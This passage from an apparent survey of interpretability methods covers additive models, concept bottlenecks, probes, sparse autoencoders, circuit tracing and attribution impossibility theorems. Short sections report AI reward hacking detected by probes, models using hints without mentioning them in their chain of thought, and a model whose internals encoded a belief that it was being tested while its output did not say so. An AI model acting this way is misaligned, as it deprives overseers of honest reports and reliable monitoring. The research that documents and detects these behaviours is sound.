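A model with a readable form can still be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six that raised each patient's risk most. One patient had a 93% probability of readmission and a score about 4.8 points above the baseline. The six terms shown for this patient add up to only about 1.5 points, less than a third of the difference. The list is therefore itself a low-dimensional summary, although anyone with the model can calculate exactly what it leaves out.

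Sokol and Vogt note that a very large decision tree, too, is transparent but no longer interpretable as a whole. They cite a study in which people who looked at a tree tended to pick the feature at the top as the most important, which isn't necessarily correct.

The individual curves can be hard to interpret too. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) explains that an EBM's curves are step functions because of the bins and trees used in training. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the curves and heat maps of EBMs and a similar neural method, NODE-GAM, are so irregular that practitioners can't meaningfully interpret them or check them against their knowledge of the subject.

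Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), allows only simple shapes. Each term covers two features and has a single peak or valley, which may be stretched, rotated or lopsided. The algorithm chooses the pairs of features during training. In a three-term model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the score for one passenger is

$$-0.010 + 0.005 - 2.012 + 0.097 \approx -1.92,$$

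which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Almost all of this comes from the second term, which strongly lowers the score of adults in the lower class.

Koike supports the complaint about irregular curves with plots of an EBM for the Titanic data, in which the curves for age and fare are jagged. He didn't test whether people make more mistakes with these plots than with his own. BAM can also be hard to interpret. Passenger class appears in two of the three terms in the Titanic model, so a reader has to combine two maps to see its effect. The models in Koike's main accuracy comparison had 15 terms.

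Some of the irregularities may also be real. Caruana and colleagues found that smoother curves missed detail and made their pneumonia model less accurate, so they thought the detail was probably real structure. But they couldn't always explain it. Their age curve jumps at 67, which they thought might be related to retirement, and again at 86, which could reflect a change in how doctors treat the very old or be an artefact. A doctor asked to approve the curve probably couldn't explain such jumps either, given that the people who built the model couldn't.

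### Prototypes and concepts

Short rules and curves don't work for images, because a single pixel means very little. Rudin describes a network with a *prototype layer*, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. During training, the network selects typical patches for each class as prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay, and learns a measure of similarity. To classify a bird, it calculates how similar parts of the photograph are to each prototype and takes a weighted sum of the similarities. It classifies one bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training images.

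This explains more than a saliency map does, because it shows what the network compares each part of the image with. But the network still computes the similarity in its hidden layers, so a person can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether that was because of their colour, their texture or the lighting.

Concept bottleneck models use words instead of patches. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the model into two parts:

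$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \hat{c} \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; \hat{y}.$$

The first part, $g$, predicts human concepts from the input. For knee X-rays, these were ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and for photographs of 200 bird species, 112 attributes such as wing colour. The second part, $f$, makes the final prediction from the concepts alone.

There are three ways to train the two parts. *Independent* training fits $f$ on the true concepts. *Sequential* training first fits $g$, then fits $f$ on the concepts $g$ predicts. *Joint* training fits both together and balances errors in the concepts against errors in the final prediction.

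The design allows people to intervene. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, they can correct that concept and get a new prediction. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. However, an intervention changes only the model's concept values and the resulting prediction. Swelling might help a model predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the disease.

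### Concept leakage

All this assumes that the number labelled "bone spur" contains only information about bone spurs. *Concept leakage* occurs when a concept's value carries other information that helps with the final prediction. In Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, one form of it is defined as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

which means that the model's version of concept $i$ tells us more about the outcome $Y$ than the true concept does.

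Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed all the 4s and 5s, so the true answer for both concepts was always "no". The model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The first part of the model predicted a probability for each concept, which reflected how much a digit looked like a 4 or a 5. The second part learned to use these differences, even though the first part was never trained on the odd-or-even task.

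In another experiment, the outcome was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were true, and the model received labels for only two of them. Those two concepts determine the outcome only when they agree, which happens half the time. A network given their true values scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The concept model scored 0.999, so it must have used information about the missing concept. It also made one of the labelled concepts look more important than it was.

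Mahinpei and colleagues tried several remedies, such as adding spare capacity for missing concepts and removing correlations between concepts, but none fully worked. Leakage can also occur in models that predict concepts accurately. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which proposes a training method that reduces leakage, finds that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection.

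Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is useful, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a model with very little leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled values identified 73.3%. The second model's training also penalised mistakes made when all the concepts were set to their true values, and correcting its concepts still improved its predictions. For a typical species, about four of the five largest weights were the same in both models.

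This is a good defence of the second model's usefulness, but people defend post hoc explanations in the same way, by saying that a partial account can still help. Espinosa Zarlenga also says that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong. Such a model makes more mistakes, but the concepts account for all of its predictions, including the mistaken ones.

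Leakage isn't inevitable. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports two tests for it. The first scrambles the concepts, and a model that relies only on their meaning should then do no better than chance. The second supplies the true concepts, and a drop in accuracy would suggest that the model had relied on something else. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a popular method that doesn't need human concept labels leaked strongly.

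### Guide Labs' five conditions

A definition from 2026 tries to specify what a model has to satisfy beyond having a readable form. It comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models such as Steerling-8B, so it has a commercial interest in the definition. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

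1. *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement*: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention on the model to within a tolerance $\xi$.
3. *Validity*: the interventions are of a kind that the model's training prepared it for.
4. *Interpretation*: the human description of each variable accurately describes what the variable encodes.
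5. *Coverage*: the variables account for at least a share $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Suppose a language model gives the word "goal" a score of 5.0, of which the concept "sports" contributes 3.0, "news" contributes 0.8, and the remaining 1.2 has no label, so coverage is 76%. According to the explanation, switching off "sports" should lower the score by 3.0. If the score falls by 2.7 instead, the model meets the agreement condition only if $\xi$ is at least 0.3. In Guide Labs' design, the concept contributions add up exactly, so this kind of error is zero by construction.

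Some other explanations fail at least one of these conditions. A surrogate lacks nativeness because the black box doesn't use the surrogate's variables. Methods that replace words with arbitrary values often lack validity because the model wasn't trained on such inputs. Guide Labs deals with this by hiding random words during training, so that the model learns to process inputs with missing words. An additive model can also lack validity. The pneumonia model would return a score for a recorded heart rate of 80, even though it had no data for rates between 40 and 120.

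Madsen and colleagues say the definition doesn't require people to understand every part of a model. It also depends on the chosen $\xi$ and $\zeta$, so "inherently interpretable" means little unless the developer states both.

Interpretation is the hardest condition to verify. Madsen and colleagues treat concept leakage as a failure of this condition, and give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Even if the explanation perfectly predicted the effect of changing the variable, the label would mislead people about what they were changing. A developer could look for this by checking whether the variable predicts gender better than the true "sports" label does, but only if they thought to test for gender.

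## The case for examining a model's internals

Guide Labs builds readable variables into a network while training it. Most neural networks have none, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for interpretable parts inside the finished network. They argue that an account based only on inputs and outputs misses the computation in between. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as a search for explanations that describe causes and mechanisms inside the model and that experiments could refute. This work assumes that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases, an assumption the paper calls "explanatory optimism".

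A small example shows what inputs and outputs can't reveal. With its values relabelled as 0 and 1, the product model from earlier sections is the logical function XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are at least two ways to compute it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B),
- (A and not B) or (B and not A).

Suppose a network computes whether exactly one of A and B is true. It could use the formula "(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)" or the formula "(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)". The two formulas give the same answer on every input, so even a complete table of inputs and outputs can't show which one the network uses. But their intermediate steps differ. If A and B are both true, both bracketed steps are true in the first formula and false in the second. Someone who could read the network's intermediate values should be able to tell which formula it uses.

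Examining a model's internals is still post hoc and still produces low-dimensional summaries. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 26 layers, and after each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 2,304 numbers called an *activation*. A passage of 512 tokens produces about 31 million of these numbers, too many for anyone to read, so researchers have to summarize them. The advantage is access to more evidence, since researchers can observe and change the steps of the computation as well as the inputs.

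### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input or of the model's behaviour from an activation $h$. The usual version is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. For Gemma-2-2B, a probe reduces 2,304 numbers to one.

An accurate probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. Suppose a loan model's activation has three numbers. The first is the applicant's income, the second is 1 for applicants from the north and 0 for everyone else, and the third is 0 for every real applicant. The output is

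$$3h_1 + 0h_2 + 5h_3.$$

A probe can identify northern applicants perfectly from $h_2$, which the model ignores. Madsen and colleagues cite studies of real networks in which probes detected information that the model didn't use for its predictions. In other studies, probes were accurate even on randomised representations.

The standard reply is to intervene by changing $h_2$ and running the rest of the model again. The output stays the same, so the model doesn't use $h_2$. But interventions can mislead too. Adding 1 to $h_3$ raises the output by 5, although $h_3$ has never affected the output for a real applicant. Like permutation importance, this test runs the model in a state that never occurs.

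Researchers therefore often insert values from a different real input. Even this can fail if they swap a direction that mixes several numbers. Suppose someone thinks the direction $h_2 + h_3$ represents the region and copies only that component from a northern applicant to a southern one. The swap adds 0.5 to both $h_2$ and $h_3$, and the output rises by 2.5. The region now seems to matter, but only because the swap activated $h_3$, a *dormant pathway*.

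A probe can be useful as an alarm even if it doesn't identify a cause. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by cheating. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. They can serve as an alarm as long as the signal keeps accompanying the cheating, but they don't explain why the system cheats.

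### Sparse autoencoders

A person has to decide in advance what a probe should look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces candidate concepts. It is based on the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. The concepts interfere little as long as only a few are active at once.

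The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a combination of a few directions and then reconstruct it:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are called *latents*, and each has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most latents at zero, for instance with the objective

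$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders converted each set of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 latents, of which only 80 to 320 were active (nonzero) at a time. A language model then reads the passages that activate a latent most and writes a label such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". At 160 active latents, one type of autoencoder reproduced 85% of the variation in the activations, so its labelled latents left out the other 15%.

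One objection is that the latents depend on the autoencoder's random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those values. In one case, with about 131,000 latents per autoencoder, only about 30% were shared across runs. If the latents were the network's own units of computation, different runs should find mostly the same ones.

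Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the right directions by constructing artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%, or 99.9% when all directions were equally common. The type of autoencoder matters, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that the autoencoder found the right directions.

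Nobody knows the right directions for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$ had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels in predicting when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
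| Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test is an intervention. For example, a researcher copies some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

Soft-frozen directions aren't very random, so these results don't support the conclusion people have drawn that random autoencoders match trained ones. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with an absolute similarity of typically about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any target. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the reproduced variation fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, so training does make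 a difference.

The concept-detection test is the least convincing. When Korznikov and colleagues froze $W_{\text{enc}}$, so that random weights determined which inputs activated a latent, the best latent was still 65% accurate, compared with 70% after full training at the same setting. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on autoencoders.

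Some researchers now think the second network, the autoencoder, may be unnecessary. Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons, the units of a network's hidden layers, each seemed to do several unrelated jobs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the evidence for this. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

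Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron adds the name "John" in response to both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Studying neurons directly would avoid the problem of autoencoders that differ by chance, but a description of the network would still be too long to read. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

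### Circuits

Latents and neurons are parts, and a *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing in 2025, which works roughly as follows:

1. Train a replacement for some of the model's layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its latents have to reproduce what the layers compute.
2. Run one prompt, and calculate how much each active latent contributes directly to later latents and to the output.
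3. Remove the weak contributions and group similar latents, which leaves a diagram with perhaps a few dozen nodes.
4. Change the corresponding activity in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

For a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram had a step for "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, and scores for the words in the prompt could not have provided it.

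The diagram, however, reduces millions of possible latents to a few dozen nodes and covers only one prompt. The replacement chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time, so for each prompt the method adds a correction that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to. The researchers wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

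### Several accounts of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit on its own, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each of those 85, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

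They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. They tested these neurons by replacing their values on one input with their values on another. In the first formula above, for example, "A or B" is false for the input (0, 0) and true for (1, 0). We can run the network on (0, 0) but give the supposed "or" neurons the values they had on (1, 0). According to the formula, the output should change from 0 to 1. The neurons pass the test if the network's output matches the formula's for this and all other such swaps.

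Reading and changing the intermediate values was supposed to show which algorithm the network used. It didn't here, because both algorithms passed perfectly and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network.

The ambiguity grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. They found no network with exactly one labelled circuit. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, so a toy network with a single task may exaggerate the problem. But the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models could be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear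 in them should show why.

A pragmatist would reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict and control a model's behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. According to Méloux and colleagues, researchers settled a dispute about dormant pathways similarly, when defenders of one method pointed out that its explanations still allowed prediction and control.

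This reply is good for someone who wants to switch off a behaviour, but less helpful for someone who wants to certify that a loan model doesn't use gender, because another explanation that passes the same tests might include gender. That person needs a stricter test that also shows that the parts left out of the explanation make no difference. Méloux and colleagues recommend moving towards such tests and doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough.

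### A model's stated reasoning

Many language models produce written reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. As an explanation, a chain of thought summarizes in words a computation with billions of steps. Unlike a surrogate, it can affect the answer, because the model uses the text as input as it continues. But it can leave out things that affected the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions a factor that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned relying on the hint. Across six kinds of hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned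 it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%.

The design is convincing because the researchers know what changed between the two prompts. But a model can easily use a hint without writing anything about it. When a hard problem requires many written steps, the text might show more of how the model reached its answer. Both models are also much older and weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

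Circuit tracing can provide a more direct comparison between a model's explanation and its computation. When Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that calculated the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

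Written reasoning may be getting less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Translating activations into text

Researchers have therefore tried to describe in words the computation that a model doesn't write out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards more accurate reconstructions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its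 release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. In principle, the two copies could use odd word choices as a private code, so that a literally false description still allowed a good reconstruction. This would resemble concept leakage, where a number carries information that its label doesn't describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They also confirmed their audit findings with independent methods, which makes those findings more trustworthy than a single unconfirmed description.

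*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers an alternative that is easier to check. A language model receives a direction and writes example texts that should strongly activate that direction. Anyone can then run the texts through the original model and measure how strongly they do. The texts activated 89% of the autoencoder latents that Feng kept out of training. However, a person still has to work out what the examples have in common.

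These translations may also cover only part of what a model does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a technique that reveals which concepts a model is ready to put into words, and tested it by changing those concepts. They found that the model can report these concepts and reason with them, but that much more of its processing is automatic.

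Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In the team's December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now concentrates on research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why models misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

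Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed models. But Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, they can provide a second check for problems that don't show up in a model's outputs or written reasoning.

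## Whether a summary can determine how a complex model behaves

The loan model from earlier sections, which has 30 yes/no features, shows how much a summary can lose. If the model simply approves or rejects each of its $2^{30}$ possible inputs, there are

$$2^{2^{30}}$$

possible models. A computer usually stores a score in 64 bits, so a list of 30 scores takes up 1,920 bits and can distinguish at most $2^{1920}$ cases. On average, each list therefore has to stand for more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different models.

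This proves that 30 scores can't identify an arbitrary model, but it proves little about real models. Almost all possible models are patternless tables of a billion decisions, which training doesn't produce. A network whose weights fit in a one-megabyte file can only be one of about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ functions. That is still far too many for 30 scores to distinguish, but someone who knows that a scoring model is additive can reconstruct it from 31 numbers.

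A summary also only has to preserve the answer to the question someone asks. If the question is whether a guarantor would get a rejected applicant approved, the answer is yes or no, which is one bit, however complicated the model is. Counting can't show whether 30 scores contain that bit. A useful impossibility result would have to show that explanations lose the answers people want from them.

### Different behaviour, same attribution

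*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP.

They treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. There are two candidate answers, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls". The user sees the attribution, but not the model, and picks one. Two numbers measure how well this works:

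- *Specificity* is the probability that the user picks the first answer when it is true.
- *Sensitivity* is the probability that the user picks the second answer when it is true.

Both refer to the worst case among all models for which that answer is true. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a fair coin gets 0.5 for each. Someone who always picks the second answer gets 0 and 1. The sum is 1 for any kind of guessing, and the theorem is that attributions can't beat it:

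$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

This holds for every rule the user might apply to the scores, under two assumptions. First, the baseline distribution must include some values of the feature outside the interval the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one such example is enough. Second, the possible models must include functions that behave in either way inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. Reasonably large networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can represent such functions. The features also need to take more than a few values, so the theorem doesn't cover the yes/no loan model.

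The proof constructs two models that the user can't tell apart:

1. Take a model that depends only on feature $j$ and rises inside the interval.
2. Outside the interval, let it follow a straight line, and leave the slope of that line open.
3. By completeness, the feature's score is $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the outer slope changes this average but doesn't affect $f(x)$ or anything else inside the interval. We can therefore choose a slope that produces any score we like.
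4. Construct a second model in the same way, with the same score, but let it fall inside the interval.

The user sees the same score in both cases and has to respond the same way, so the response is wrong for at least one of the models.

Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any summary will give some different models the same description. They add that these models can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. Conversely, two models that behave identically near the input can have very different scores.

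A simple function shows the problem without any special construction. Take $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline that is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8. The outputs are

- $f(1) = 0$,
- $f(-0.8) = 0.64 + 0.8 = 1.44$,
- $f(0.8) = 0.64 - 0.8 = -0.16$.

The average over the baseline is 0.64, so the attribution is $0 - 0.64 = -0.64$. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $2x - 1 = +1$, and raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. The negative score correctly indicates that the output is below the average, but it would be wrong to infer from it that increasing $x$ lowers the output.

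This kind of error is common among functions of the form $ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the same baseline. The slope at 1 is positive if $a$ exceeds 0.5, but the attribution is positive only if $a$ exceeds about 2.78. For about 31% of these functions, $a$ falls between the two values, so the signs disagree. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the share is at least a quarter for a wider range of powers and baselines.

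People draw such conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, since a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But a zero score can mislead for yes/no features too, as an example later in this section shows.

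### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions fail for networks trained in the ordinary way. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples per network.

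To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of each example in which one feature varied by up to 10% of its range, and ran the network on all of them. They then asked two questions:

- **Recourse:** does the output tend to be higher when the feature increases than when it decreases? The test predicted "yes" if the feature's score was above a threshold.
- **Spurious features:** does the output vary unusually strongly with this feature? The test predicted "yes" if the size of the score, ignoring its sign, was above a threshold.

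They repeated the tests with 40 thresholds. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

These results suggest that the theorem is relevant to models people actually train. However, some of the failures at recourse probably have a simpler cause. Suppose the model is $2x$ and the average input is 0. SHAP gives a score of −2 at $x = -1$ and +2 at $x = 1$, even though the output rises with $x$ at both points. With a threshold of zero, the test would wrongly predict a fall at $x = -1$. Dividing each score by the feature's signed distance from the average would give the correct slope of 2 at both points.

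This could also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of zero, the average. No feature can be below its minimum, so in a linear model the score always has the same sign as the slope. The experiments are therefore good evidence against using the sign of a score as advice, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no useful information. The theorem doesn't have this weakness because it covers every way of interpreting a score, including this division.

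The image test was also hard because it counted each pixel as a feature, while people who look at a heat map usually care about regions. A method could highlight the right part of an image and still fail to predict the effect of making one pixel slightly brighter.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation narrows down the model's predictions for other inputs. The recipient already knows something about the model, such as that it is a decision tree, which limits it to a class $\mathcal{F}$. Learning the prediction for an input $x_0$ leaves only the models in $\mathcal{F}$ that make this prediction, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Learning the explanation leaves only those that would also get the same explanation, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

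Now draw a random sample $S$ of other inputs and list every combination of predictions that the remaining models could make on it. The explanation is *informative* if, for a large enough sample, it has a positive probability of making this list shorter:

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0.$$

How informative an explanation is depends on what the recipient already knows. For example, a recipient who knows that a model is linear can work out the whole function from its gradient and one prediction. The gradient adds nothing if the recipient already knew it.

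Günther and colleagues proved the following results for tables of continuous features:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope | Functions with limits on both the slope and how fast it changes |
| Interventional SHAP | Trees of any depth, and additive models made of them | Trees up to a fixed depth |
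| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Strong counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

For gradients, the proof starts with the true model $f$ and any other model $g$ that makes the same prediction at $x_0$. The sampled inputs are all at least a small distance from $x_0$, so we can replace $g$ with $f$ in a tiny region around $x_0$ that contains none of them, and join the two functions smoothly. The result has the same gradient as $f$ at $x_0$ and makes the same predictions as $g$ on the whole sample. Since this works for every $g$, the gradient doesn't rule out any predictions on the sample. If the slope can change only slowly, the region is too small for the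 join, and the gradient becomes informative.

The same argument limits Bilodeau and colleagues' claim that the gradient always shows whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. In their proof, how small the changes must be depends on the model. If we fix the size in advance, a model can be flat at $x_0$ but steep right next to it, and its zero gradient there doesn't distinguish it from a model that is flat everywhere.

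The result for additive models is more surprising, because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in them. But if the contribution of age comes from a very deep tree, it can be −3 at age 40.0 and +3 at age 40.1. The score for one person is correct but doesn't limit the model's prediction for anyone of even a slightly different age.

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals determine more of a model's behavior because they guarantee its decision for a whole region. Software usually finds weak counterfactuals, which describe only one other point.

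Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, as long as the anchors don't overlap. Each explanation restricts the model only on an arbitrarily small part of the input space.

This definition of "informative" counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. By that standard, if the model could be any continuous function, we can learn nothing about its next prediction from even a thousand others. But if a model is right in 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be fairly confident that its accuracy is within about two percentage points of 90%, no matter how complex it is. The measured fit of a surrogate provides the same kind of evidence. Günther and colleagues leave an extension to such probabilistic conclusions for future research.

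The definition is also lenient because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all. Günther and colleagues also consider functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. With two cells per feature, such a function works like the loan model, and SHAP is informative about it. But 30 scores only put some constraint on a billion outputs, so we may still learn almost nothing about any particular output. Günther and colleagues therefore think a good explanation must be informative, but that this isn't enough to make it good. They also think uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

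### Neighbourhoods, irrelevant features and audits

The choice of neighbourhood causes a further problem. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model to the complex model near the input. They differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the fit.

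Han and colleagues prove that no explanation fits well in every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the explanation. For example, LIME's line for $x^3 - 3x$ sloped down with a small neighbourhood and up with a large one. On its own, this result is weaker than Bilodeau and colleagues' result, because the explanation might fail only in neighbourhoods that nobody cares about.

Their experiment shows why the choice still matters. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from country data, then changed the features that each method ranked as least important. If a ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers set the features to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise. The design of such a test can therefore determine which method does best.

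Another group of results concerns SHAP in particular. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example that we can work out by hand. With one choice of its parameter, the model is:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

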